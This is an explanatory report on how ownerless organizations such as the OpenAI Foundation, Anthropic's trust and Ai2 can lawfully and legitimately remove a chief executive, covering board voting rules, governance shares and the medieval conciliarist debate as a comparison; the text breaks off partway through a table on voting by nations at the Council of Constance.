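# How an ownerless AI organization can legitimately remove its leader

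## Organizations without owners and what it means to remove their leader

An ownerless organization is one in which no one has both a claim on the profits and the right to elect the board. Most charities and many foundations and trusts fit this description. The bodies at the top of two leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers do too. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust chooses most of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The leader of such a developer is the person who runs it, usually a chief executive, who may also sit on the board. If that leader is dishonest, reckless or bad at the job, there are no owners at the top to replace them. Another person or group must have the power to remove the leader, and staff, funders and courts need a reason to accept the decision.

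### How shareholders replace a chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires, oversees and fires the chief executive. Anthropic notes in an account of its governance that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Shareholders almost never dismiss the chief executive themselves. Those who are unhappy can vote against sitting directors or back rival candidates who promise to replace the chief executive.

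Shareholders can also sell their shares. The legal scholar Velasco counts this and the vote for directors as a shareholder's two fundamental rights. When bad management lowers the share price, an outsider can buy a majority cheaply and elect a new board to replace the chief executive. The prospect of such a takeover may push the existing board to act first. Shareholders can also sue directors who breach their duties of care and loyalty to the company. A suit seldom removes a chief executive, but it gives directors a reason not to shield one.

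An organization without shareholders has none of these checks. Nobody outside the board votes, there are no shares for a bidder to buy, and no stockholder can sue. The board can still fire the chief executive, but often nobody can fire the board. *Members as Monitors*, a survey of nonprofit law in the fifty states and the District of Columbia, contrasts nonprofits with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. A board that answers to nobody is normal among nonprofits, but when Snap issued shares without votes in 2017, investors protested and major stock indexes dropped the company.

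*Members as Monitors* considers who else might oversee such an organization, using the law professor David Schizer's test that a good overseer needs the incentive to watch, the information to judge and the influence to change things. Regulators have influence but little incentive or information, and 31% of American jurisdictions had at most one full-time employee enforcing charity law. Beneficiaries often know what is going on and care about it, but courts rarely let them sue. Donors can stop giving, but they have no formal say and often disagree with one another. The remaining candidates are the directors themselves, who are mostly volunteers. In an Urban Institute study of more than 5,000 American nonprofits, only 32% of boards were very active in monitoring the organization's performance. That figure is weak evidence about the board of a prominent AI laboratory, because it covers nonprofits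 at large and the laboratory's directors have far more at stake in their reputations. But even a diligent board would have no overseer above it, because the legal structure does not provide one.

### The legal forms

A nonprofit corporation may not distribute its profits to insiders. Its founders usually choose whether it has voting members. As Brakman Reiser writes in *Dismembering Civil Society*, "For today's nonprofits, internal democracy is optional."

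Where voting members exist, they do much of what shareholders do. In California, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, they elect directors and can remove them without cause, meaning without showing a ground such as dishonesty or breach of duty. (People who buy a museum "membership" for free entry are not members in this sense.) The official comment to a nonprofit statute in the South Carolina House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (1994) gives a reason for such a power. Directors often serve staggered terms, so only some of them face election in any one year. In a fight for control, the right to remove the whole board at once lets members act without waiting for the remaining terms to end.

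Most charities have no voting members, so their boards are self-perpetuating. Lawyers Alliance (2022) explains that the current directors of such a board elect their own replacements. Under the D.C. Code's *§ 29–404.01. No requirement of members*, a vote of the board satisfies any rule that would otherwise require a vote of the members. Ontario nonprofits can reach the same result even with members. CLEO's *Self-perpetuating boards* applies the term to a nonprofit whose members and directors are the same people, so the directors elect themselves.

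Trusts differ in that they need not be corporations. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property and must use it for a charitable purpose. The trust document usually specifies who appoints and replaces them. A court can remove a trustee who misbehaves, and in the United States the state attorney general normally acts for the public.

Private trusts ordinarily have named beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee, but a purpose trust has none. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were outside counsel to Anthropic, describe it as a trust that trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. They point to the Delaware statute that lets the trust document name someone to enforce the trust. Without such a person, nobody inside the arrangement could hold the trustees to their duties.

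The meaning of "foundation" varies by country. In much of continental Europe, a foundation is a distinct legal form, a fund with its own legal personality and no members. In the United States, the word usually describes what an organization does or how it is taxed, and the organization's legal form is a nonprofit corporation or a charitable trust. Anyone asking who can remove the head of an American foundation therefore needs to know which of these two forms it has.

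The last arrangement starts with a company that does have shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This requirement changes what directors may consider but not how they are elected. Anthropic acknowledges that its own charter lets directors balance public interests against profit without making them accountable to the public. Some companies therefore add a governance share, which carries the right to elect or remove directors but little or no money. A charity or trust that holds this share can control the board of a company whose profits go mainly to others.

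### Which AI developers have no owners

Some AI developers are entirely nonprofit. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a Seattle research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* lists its 2024 revenue as $206 million. Ai2 changed leaders in 2026 without any visible fight. GeekWire reported that Ali Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive after two and a half years, that he and the board's chair had discussed the move for about six months, and that the board had named an interim chief and begun a search. Because Farhadi left willingly, the episode confirms that the board fills the post but doesn't show what would have happened if he had refused to go. Ai2 has no owner, but some parties have more influence than others. An Allen family entity provides major funding, and Jody Allen sits on the board.

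EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and incorporated as a nonprofit in early 2023. It has 15 full- and part-time staff, and there is little distinction on its server between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators. Such a community can feel like a democracy, but taking part does not by itself make anyone a voting member of the nonprofit.

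The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started LawZero in Montréal as a nonprofit that would prioritize "safety over commercial imperatives" (LawZero, 2025). In January 2026 it announced a six-member board (LawZero, 2026). Bengio sits on the board and is also co-president and scientific director, so the board that oversees LawZero's leaders includes one of them.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no shareholders, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that has shareholders. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The outside investors share in the profits, but the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them through a governance share. The California Attorney General's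 *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) identifies this share as Class N stock.

Anthropic has gone furthest toward becoming an ordinary company. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). A purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds the company's Class T stock, which carries no economic rights but gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). That majority is four of seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The co-founders control the election of the remaining three through another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters.

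OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore ownerless only at the top. Both have shareholders who collect the gains and bear the losses. OpenAI's Foundation resembles an owner, since it holds a large stake in the company and picks the whole board, but nobody owns the Foundation. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial interest in the company choose most of the board. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on the remaining seats, so even a buyer of every Anthropic share on sale at Nasdaq could not replace the chief executive.

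### What "removal" can mean

"Removing" a leader can mean dismissing an officer from a job or taking a director off the board. The board of a company or charity normally dismisses an officer by majority vote and usually needs no cause, though an employment contract may require it to pay compensation. The power to remove a director generally belongs to whoever elected or appointed that director.

The difference between dismissing a chief executive and removing a director matters because leaders often hold both posts. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and a director of its Foundation, and Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of its directors. If a board dismisses such a person only as chief executive, they may remain a director, with a vote and a right to see board papers. Farhadi left both positions at Ai2, so its board did not face this problem.

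Sometimes the people who can remove the leader must be removed too. If a board refuses to dismiss a failing leader, perhaps because the leader picked its members, someone has to change the board first. If trustees choose the board and the trustees are the problem, someone has to replace them before the board can change.

| Form | Dismisses the chief executive | Removes a director | Can displace those who remove directors |
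|---|---|---|---|
| Company with ordinary shareholders | The board | The shareholders | A buyer of enough shares |
| Nonprofit with voting members | The board | The members | Whoever can end a membership under the bylaws |
| Nonprofit with a self-perpetuating board | The board | The other directors | Nobody inside; a court, in some cases |
| Company under a governance share | The company's board | The holder of the share | Whoever can replace the holder's own board or trustees, or change the share's rights |

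The forms differ most in the right-hand column, where the answer is often hardest to find. With a governance share, the same question arises again about the holder, which has its own board or trustees. People lower on the organization chart may also have the final say. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

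### Validity, control and legitimacy

A removal is valid if it follows the rules, meaning that the right people voted, in sufficient number, after proper notice. It is effective if staff, banks and suppliers follow the new leader instead of the old one. It is legitimate if those affected have good reason to accept it. Whether they actually accept it is a separate question, because people may accept a removal out of fear or resist one because it threatens the value of their shares.

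Suppose a research charity has five directors, and its bylaws let any three of them dismiss the chief executive at a meeting called with a week's notice. Three directors give notice, hold the meeting and vote the chief executive out without giving a reason. The removal is valid. On Monday, the finance office and the engineers who hold the computer passwords still take orders from the old chief executive, so the board lacks control. By Friday, the bank has accepted the new signatures and the engineers have given in, so the board has control as well. A week later, the staff learn that the three directors acted because the chief executive would not hire the son of one of them. The removal is still valid, since the bylaws required no reason, and the successor is already at work, but the staff have no good reason to accept what happened.

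Different facts could reverse the result. If the chief executive had faked safety tests, but the directors gave five days' notice when the bylaws required seven, the staff would have good reason to want the removal to stand, but a court might still invalidate it.

In a company with shareholders, the standard view is that directors may legitimately dismiss a chief executive because the owners elected them. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), an opinion found in Open Casebook's *The Problem of Incumbent Control*, the Delaware Court of Chancery called the shareholders' vote the "ideological underpinning" of directors' legitimate power. No owners elect a self-perpetuating board, so its directors need another justification. They can appeal to the rules, the charity's mission, the consent of the people who work there or court supervision, but it is far from obvious which of these is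 enough.

### The medieval church as a comparison

The Latin church of the later Middle Ages also had no owner and no agreed authority over its leader. Cardinals elected a pope for life, and churchmen disagreed about whether anyone on earth was entitled to judge him. They argued about this for centuries, and the Western Schism of 1378 to 1417, when two and eventually three men claimed to be pope, forced them to act on their arguments. The church's history is therefore a rare record of people working out how to remove a leader who has no agreed superior. The analogy between popes and chief executives is this report's own, not a finding of historians or company lawyers, and it has limits. Kings put pressure on popes, sometimes by force, but no state had courts whose authority over the papacy both sides accepted, whereas a Delaware judge can rule on who sits on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic.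 Outside a schism, a priest who lost confidence in the pope had no other church to work for, while an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor within days. Popes also claimed to hold their office from God, so anyone who wanted to depose one had to explain how people could take away what they had not given. A chief executive can make no such claim, because their authority comes from a vote of the board.

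## The view that a lawful board vote is enough

The simplest view of removal is that a lawful board vote is enough, because the board also appoints the chief executive by vote. On this view, once the directors have met after proper notice and enough of them have voted to dismiss the leader, staff, funders and investors should accept the result, whatever they think of the reasons.

This view is attractive mainly because it leaves little to argue about. Everyone can find out beforehand who the directors are and how many votes a dismissal takes, and the minutes show afterwards whether there were enough votes. Every extra condition adds something to dispute: if the board also had to prove misconduct, someone would have to judge the proof. If the staff had to agree, someone would have to decide whether contractors count as staff and how large a majority is enough. Until such disputes were settled,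 the organization would have a leader whose orders half the staff might not follow.

A quick decision also denies the leader time to fight back. A chief executive controls much of what the board sees, and a long formal process gives the executive weeks to rally supporters or alter records. Delay could be especially harmful at an AI developer. At OpenAI, as Stokel-Walker notes, the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of Foundation directors can intervene. Directors who believed that this person was hiding test results could not reasonably wait for a trial.

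The law also obliges the OpenAI Foundation's directors to put its mission first, a duty that others in the dispute lack, such as staff who may worry about their shares and investors who may worry about their money. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), the directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, not to the chief executive. A leader who accepts a post on these terms has also agreed in advance that the board may end the appointment.

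### Dismissing an officer and removing a director

A board can usually dismiss officers without cause, which lawyers describe by saying that officers "serve at the pleasure of the board". This is the default rule for California nonprofits, and Delaware corporations often write it into their bylaws. OpenAI, then a small charity, included it in its first bylaws, which it adopted in January 2016 and later filed with California as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Those bylaws made the president the chief executive and allowed the board to remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's employment contract.

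Directors are harder to remove. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, section 141(k) of the General Corporation Law lets holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove one director or the whole board, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need cause unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Another exception applies to companies with cumulative voting, which lets a minority put all its votes on one candidate, and protects a director whom that minority could have elected. Section 141(j) extends these rules to nonprofits and other corporations without stock, with members taking the place of shareholders. Neither provision lets directors remove one another.

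California gives the directors of its own nonprofits more power over their colleagues. Under section 5221 of the Corporations Code, a board can declare a seat vacant on a few listed grounds, such as a felony conviction or a court's finding that the director breached a duty. Section 5222 lets a nonprofit's members remove a director without cause. If it has no members, a majority of the directors then in office can do so. The board of a California charity without members can therefore remove its chief executive from the board without showing cause.

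OpenAI reached much the same result under Delaware law by making its directors the members. Under the 2016 bylaws, a person's membership began and ended with their seat on the board. Only the members could elect or remove directors, and they could remove them without cause. The same few people acted as the board when they dismissed an officer and as the members when they removed a director, with different voting rules for each role.

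OpenAI's governing documents did not make clear who could remove a director. The certificate of incorporation, which ranks above the bylaws, stated that the corporation "shall not have any members". The bylaws let the board remove a director only if the certificate allowed it, and the certificate didn't. A removed director could have argued that nobody had the power to remove them. That argument would probably have failed, because Delaware law requires a nonstock corporation to have members and, where its documents don't identify them, treats the people entitled to elect the directors as the members. But establishing who the "known body" was would still have required a lawyer.

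### Counting votes on a board of six

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws show how much can depend on procedure, although the members could amend them and they may not bind the Foundation today. The president or any two directors could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice by telephone or email. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but not the purpose. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could act for the board. Directors could take part by telephone. Nothing in the bylaws themselves stopped a leader from voting on their own dismissal.

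Suppose a board under these rules has six directors: the leader, two allies and three critics. A quorum is four. The critics call a meeting and move to dismiss the leader as chief executive.

| Who attends | Quorum | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Yes | 4 | Fails, 3 to 3 |
| The critics and two from the leader's side | Yes | 3 | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| The critics and one from the leader's side | Yes | 3 | Passes, 3 to 1 |
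| The critics alone | No | None possible | No valid meeting |

The leader keeps the job if everyone on their side joins the board call or if all of them stay away. If just one ally is absent, the dismissal passes and is as valid as a unanimous one. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the motion needs a majority of those present.

The three critics could not remove the leader from the board in the same way. Section 141(k) requires a majority of everyone entitled to vote, including absentees, so the critics would need four of the six votes. Until they had a fourth, the former chief executive would stay on the board and help choose the successor.

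Now suppose that one ally changes sides. The four critics are a quorum by themselves and can win any vote, and they may not need a meeting. The members could act in writing, without notice, if as many of them signed as would have to vote in favor with everyone present, which here is four. The board could also act in writing, but only if every director signed, and the leader is unlikely to sign their own dismissal. So the four could first sign a document, as members, removing the leader and the last ally from the board. They would then be the entire board, so they could dismiss the leader as chief executive by signing a second document the same afternoon, without any warning.

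A leader with three allies could use the same procedure to remove two directors who had started asking awkward questions. Anyone who thinks a lawful vote is enough seems bound to accept that removal. They could reply that directors who remove critics to protect a leader breach their duty of loyalty, and that a court may undo the removal. This is a good reply, but it changes the original view. A lawful vote is then enough only if the directors cast it in good faith for the sake of the mission, and someone other than the directors has to judge whether they did.

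### From the OpenAI Foundation to the chief executive

Removing OpenAI's leader now involves two boards. Only the company's board can dismiss Sam Altman directly, but the Foundation's board chooses that board's members. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, the agreement with California gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove them, but the agreement does not use the word "sole" for that power.

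Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, explains that under the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders may not use this power to remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months.

Shareholders have no easy way to enlarge their role. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create other shares that carry votes on directors, except in some share issues, such as those for acquisitions. It cannot amend its certificate in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the stock.

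The company had seven directors when it reorganized in October 2025. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. That makes nine company directors, if nobody has left since.

The Foundation could replace all nine directors in a day. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors "at any time", and the one-third limit does not apply to it. The new directors could then meet and dismiss Altman. The Foundation would have to find enough qualified people, because a majority of the company's board must be independent of management and the chair of the Foundation's safety committee may not sit on it. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a change of control or a cut in the Class N rights,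 but not before replacing directors. Delaware has a vaguer condition, which requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and replacing an entire board might well be one.

Determined shareholders could do much less. At the time of the reorganization, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and the other shareholders held 74%. With those holdings and one vote per share, if the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need two-thirds of all votes, or about 90% of their shares. They would need Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders held only 47%.

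Even if the shareholders managed it, they could remove only three of the nine directors in twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The three would also keep their seats on the Foundation's board, where the shareholders have no vote. Removing a majority would require a second round the following year, by which time the Foundation would have filled the first three vacancies. The shareholders could remove Altman from the company's board, but they could not dismiss him as chief executive.

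Their power could still matter in a close vote. If the company's directors favored dismissing Altman by five votes to four, investors who wanted to keep him could try to remove three of the five. The Foundation could fill the vacancies as soon as its own board voted, so this would at most delay his dismissal. Not For Private Gain still argues that any such power weakens the Foundation's control, because shareholders can use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission.

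### Boards that choose their own successors

All this assumes that the directors are willing to act. A self-perpetuating board chooses its own members, so a leader who is also a director votes on every new one. The leader often has more influence than that one vote, since they are likely to know the candidates and understand the organization better than part-time directors do. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the president also chaired every board meeting. After some years, a leader may answer to a board made up mostly of people they helped recruit, even if everyone has acted honestly.

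Critics see a version of this problem at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that Vélez and Vince each run a company that is an important enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. It argues that most directors on the two boards have customer relationships, investments or other interests that could affect their judgment when the mission and profit conflict. The boards pass a narrow test of independence because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but the company's board decides for itself which outside interests disqualify a director.

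These ties are evidence of an interest in OpenAI's commercial success, not of loyalty to Altman. A large customer might be the first to want a better chief executive. But the Foundation exists for the situation where the mission requires a new leader and the change would disrupt the business. In that situation, a director whose own company depends on OpenAI's products has a reason to oppose removal.

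Defenders of self-perpetuating boards can fairly answer that ordinary companies are not so different, since shareholders usually approve whichever candidates the existing board puts forward. Helping to choose directors also doesn't guarantee a leader their support. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days. But a charity with no outside members has nobody who can vote out a passive board, as shareholders can.

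### Two boards with nearly the same members

The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to oversee the company, but everyone on the company's board also sits on the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless" and would mainly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors with seats on both boards not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

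OpenAI says that having many of the same people on both boards keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". This is a serious argument for someone who values a quick and final decision, because two boards with different members could disagree about the leader for months, each claiming to act for the mission. But a second board made up of the same people is unlikely to catch the first one's mistakes.

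The directors' duties also depend on which board they are sitting on. At the Foundation they must serve the mission. At the company they may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, but they can also weigh shareholders' interests on other matters. Dismissing a chief executive for hiding test results would seem to be a safety decision, unlike dismissing one for missing sales targets. Many real cases would fall in between, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The agreement with California requires yearly training to remind directors who serve on both boards which duties apply.

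A stronger reply to the critics is that some directors now serve only the Foundation. California and Delaware required at least two such directors within a year of the reorganization. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both men attend meetings of the company's board as non-voting observers. Christiano does not look like a director chosen to reassure management. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

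Having both boards vote changes less than one might expect, because their memberships overlap. With Christiano, and again assuming no departures, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If everyone votes and each board decides by simple majority, a decision takes six votes at the Foundation and five at the company.

- If five or more of the nine shared directors want Altman gone, they can dismiss him at the company without the Foundation's help.
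- If three or fewer do, adding Kolter and Christiano gives them at most five votes at the Foundation, which is one too few.
- If exactly four do, they lose at the company, but with Kolter and Christiano they have six votes at the Foundation and can replace the company's directors.

Between the reorganization and Christiano's appointment, the Foundation could not remove a chief executive whom a full company board wanted to keep. It had ten directors and, as now, needed six votes, so Kolter would have needed five of the shared directors on his side, and five could already dismiss Altman at the company. Christiano's appointment made such a removal possible, but only if the directors split in a very particular way.

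Directors can persuade as well as vote. Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. This is decent evidence that the Foundation can hold up a release. It is weaker evidence that the Foundation could remove Altman, who would have far more to lose and more reason to resist. The Foundation also has few resources of its own for such a dispute. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive. Directors considering whether to replace Altman might have to rely on information from people who report to him.

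### The planned share offering

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public but has not set a date. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed the paperwork (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out an offering that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

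An offering need not affect the Foundation's power to choose directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out that the Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI and regard this as a risk that investors need to know about, though someone worried about the mission would see it as a safeguard.

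The size of the Foundation's stake does matter when shareholders try to remove a director. If new shares reduced it to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to do so against the Foundation's wishes, compared with about 90% at the time of the reorganization. If the Foundation sold all its shares, they would need only two-thirds. But thousands of small public investors would be harder to organize than a few large private ones.

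Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the offering. Under the agreement with California, an amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors needs the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving it. If the two boards have not changed when such an amendment comes up, nine of the eleven people deciding on it will also be directors of the company.

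## The view that the whole body may remove its head

If a board protects a failing leader, the lawful-vote view gives nobody else a way to act, but conciliarism does. Its medieval defenders held that a pope exercises authority belonging to the whole church, so a general council representing the church may judge him and in some cases depose him. A modern version would let a wider group, such as members, staff or the public, remove a leader whom the directors want to keep.

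### A corporation and its head

The theory grew out of the church's own law, as the historian Brian Tierney argued in *Foundations of the conciliar theory* (1955). Sarovcova (2023), in *Brian Tierney, Foundations of the Conciliar Theory*, credits him with the first convincing account of its roots among the canonists, the church's lawyers. The book starts with canonists' theories of church government between 1140 and 1220, then turns to the structure of a single church corporation and to the whole church as a corporation.

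*Nominalism and Conciliarism* (Retallick, 2019) summarizes the legal idea. A medieval corporation was a group of people whom the law treated as one entity, able to own property, make contracts and sue. Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century Italian canonist, held that a ruler outranks each member of a corporation but not the corporation itself, and so has to follow its rules like everyone else. For example, a club president may be allowed to tell any one member to stop talking without being allowed to overrule a vote of all the members.

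Hostiensis applied this to the Roman church, by which he meant the pope and the cardinals. He held that papal authority belonged to all of them together. John of Paris, who died in 1306, and later conciliarists adapted the idea so that either the cardinals or a general council could depose a pope in case of necessity. Hostiensis's corporation was about the size of a board that includes the chief executive, while the general council represented a far larger body.

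### Necessity and delegated power

In 1380 and 1381, soon after the schism began, Conrad of Gelnhausen and Henry of Langenstein, two German theologians at Paris, argued that a general council could meet without a pope's summons. Under canon law, only a pope could summon one, and neither rival pope wanted a council that might depose him. Both theologians appealed to equity, or *epikeia*, the principle that no lawmaker can foresee every case, so people may set aside the letter of a law when following it would defeat its purpose. Thomas Aquinas's example was that the duty to return borrowed property does not require anyone to return a sword to a madman. The theologians reasoned that the rule about summoning councils existed for the good of the church but in a schism kept it divided, so it could be set aside. Henry also argued that the right to elect a pope had originally belonged to the bishops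 and returned to them if the cardinals abused it.

Jean Gerson, the chancellor of the University of Paris, adopted the argument from equity late. The encyclopedia entry *Gerson, Jean De* dates his first use of it to 1409, just before the Council of Pisa, which cardinals had called without either claimant's approval.

Equity can justify holding a council, but it doesn't explain why a pope should obey one. An argument from necessity also seems to hold only while the necessity lasts. Francesco Zabarella, an Italian canonist and cardinal, had a more durable argument. According to BiblicalTraining's *Francesco Zabarella*, he described the church as a corporation over which the pope presided, with limited powers that its members had conferred on him. If the pope failed to call a council in the crisis, the right to call it passed to the cardinals, and if they did nothing, to the emperor as representative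 of the whole people. Zabarella therefore didn't need to set the law aside, because the law as he understood it already specified who could call a council if the pope didn't.

Gerson and Pierre d'Ailly, a French theologian and cardinal, concentrated on how far a pope's authority extended. D'Ailly wrote that the pope has power over all the clergy "distributively", meaning one by one or group by group, but not "collectively". Gerson made nearly the same distinction about all the faithful. Retallick notes that scholars have read such phrases as other ways of calling the church a corporation. But the two men described different bodies, since most of the faithful were not clergy.

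### Haec Sancta

The Council of Constance had to choose among these arguments in the spring of 1415, after John XXIII, the claimant who had summoned it, fled the city. Tanner's *Council of Constance 1414-18* prints both versions of its answer. On March 30 Zabarella read out a short version, in which the council claimed that its power came directly from Christ and that everyone, even a pope, had to obey it on matters of faith and on ending the schism. The council passed the full decree, known as Haec Sancta, on April 6. This version extended the duty to obey to the general reform of the church and threatened punishment for anyone, even a pope, who stubbornly refused to obey this council "or any other legitimately assembled general council" on these matters. Neither version mentioned deposition by name.

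Scholars disagree about whether Haec Sancta was a standing rule or an emergency measure. McNally's *Conciliarism and the Papacy* sets out the main positions. The church historian Hubert Jedin thought the council passed it to deal with John's flight and that it lost its force when the emergency ended. Joseph Gill thought it never had any force, because the session that passed it lacked papal confirmation. The theologian Hans Küng considered it permanently binding.

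The historian Michiel Decaluwe, quoted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Michiel Decaluwe on Haec sancta (1415) from the Council of Constance* (2025), gives a grammatical reason for reading the decree Haec sancta narrowly. On this reading, the council wrote that anyone of papal dignity, if such a person existed, should obey the Council of Constance, rather than that even a pope should obey a general council. With three claimants to the papacy, all doubtful, the council was the only authority that was certainly not false.

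Morrissey (2022) argues in *After Six Hundred Years* that the words about other councils are hard to reconcile with reading the text as purely an emergency measure. Those words are also missing from the March 30 version. According to the heading that Tanner prints, Zabarella had shortened the text against the wishes of the nations, the regional groups in which the council voted, and they restored it a week later. The wider claim is therefore unlikely to have been included by accident. But it doesn't follow that the council meant to govern the church from then on. McNally quotes Tierney's view that in normal times a pope and a council would issue decrees together. The most plausible reading, and roughly McNally's, is that the text set a permanent rule for abnormal times.

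Scholars also used to argue about whether Martin V, the pope elected at Constance in 1417, had approved Haec Sancta. He said he accepted what the council had done on matters of faith "in a conciliar manner", which leaves the question largely open. Küng thought his approval was irrelevant, and this seems right, because a council that outranks the pope doesn't need his consent, and anyone who insists on it has already rejected the decree.

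### Frequens and the value of a fixed date

Constance passed a second decree, Frequens, in October 1417, about a month before Martin's election. According to Hanover College's *Council of Constance*, the decree required the next council after five years, another seven years after that one closed, and then one every ten years. A month before each council ended, the pope had to name the place of the next one with the council's consent.

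Morrissey notes that William Durandus had already called for frequent councils in 1311. But the schedule fixed the weak point in the theory, which was that somebody had to call the assembly. When a meeting needs a summons, critics of a leader must organize in the open before they have any protection, and the leader can treat the summons as an act of rebellion. Holding a scheduled meeting does not imply an accusation. The leader also knows years in advance that there will be questions, which may improve behavior even if nobody proposes a removal. A regular council can review decisions as well as people. In NLNRAC's *The Catholic Concordance*, the later conciliarist Nicholas of Cusa argues that even a pope's judgments need re-examination.

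Ten years is a long time to wait for a review, and McNally thinks the interval limited councils to general oversight and crises, leaving daily government to the pope. The decree also depended on popes to follow it. Martin did, summoning councils for 1423 and 1431, but Frequens did not stay in operation. McNally counts thirteen councils that would have met between Constance and the Council of Trent in the 1540s if it had.

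### Testing the premises

The conciliarist case for removal depends on five premises:

1. The leader's authority comes from the body and still belongs to it.
2. An assembly can represent the body.
3. The assembly can meet without the leader's consent.
4. Its vote counts as the body's decision.
5. It will not keep the leader's power for itself.

Papalists rejected the first premise because they thought the pope's power came from God. The premise is also doubtful for a modern charity, because its directors get their powers from its charter and state law. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but humanity never appointed OpenAI's directors or gave them their powers. The premise is clearly true only where an organization has voting members.

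The second premise was already questionable at Constance. Gerson's body was all the faithful, but the people who spoke for it were churchmen, scholars and the envoys of rulers. Neither ordinary laypeople nor women could vote. Jacques Almain, a Paris theologian who defended conciliarism in 1512, raised another difficulty. Retallick argues that Almain saw a council as no more than its individual members. If such a council excommunicated a pope, only those same people could lift the sentence, unless the pope was dying. On this view, a temporary assembly that removed a leader by mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. A corporation that outlives its members avoids this problem because next year's meeting has the same authority as this year's.

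On the third premise, the conciliarists offered equity, Zabarella's line of succession and the calendar as ways for a council to meet even if the pope opposed it. Days after John fled, the Council of Constance added a rule against dissolution, declaring that his departure had not dissolved it and that nobody could move it without its agreement. Any assembly with power over a leader probably needs both kinds of protection, since a leader who cannot prevent a meeting may still be able to end it.

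The fourth premise leaves open how votes are counted. Crowder (1969), in *Politics and the Councils of the Fifteenth Century*, explains that the Council of Constance voted by nations to offset the large number of Italians. There were four nations at first, and the council acted when all four agreed. Suppose, using the invented numbers below, that 200 people attend and each nation decides by majority.

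| Nation | People | Needed to carry the nation | Enough to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 110 | 56 | 55 |
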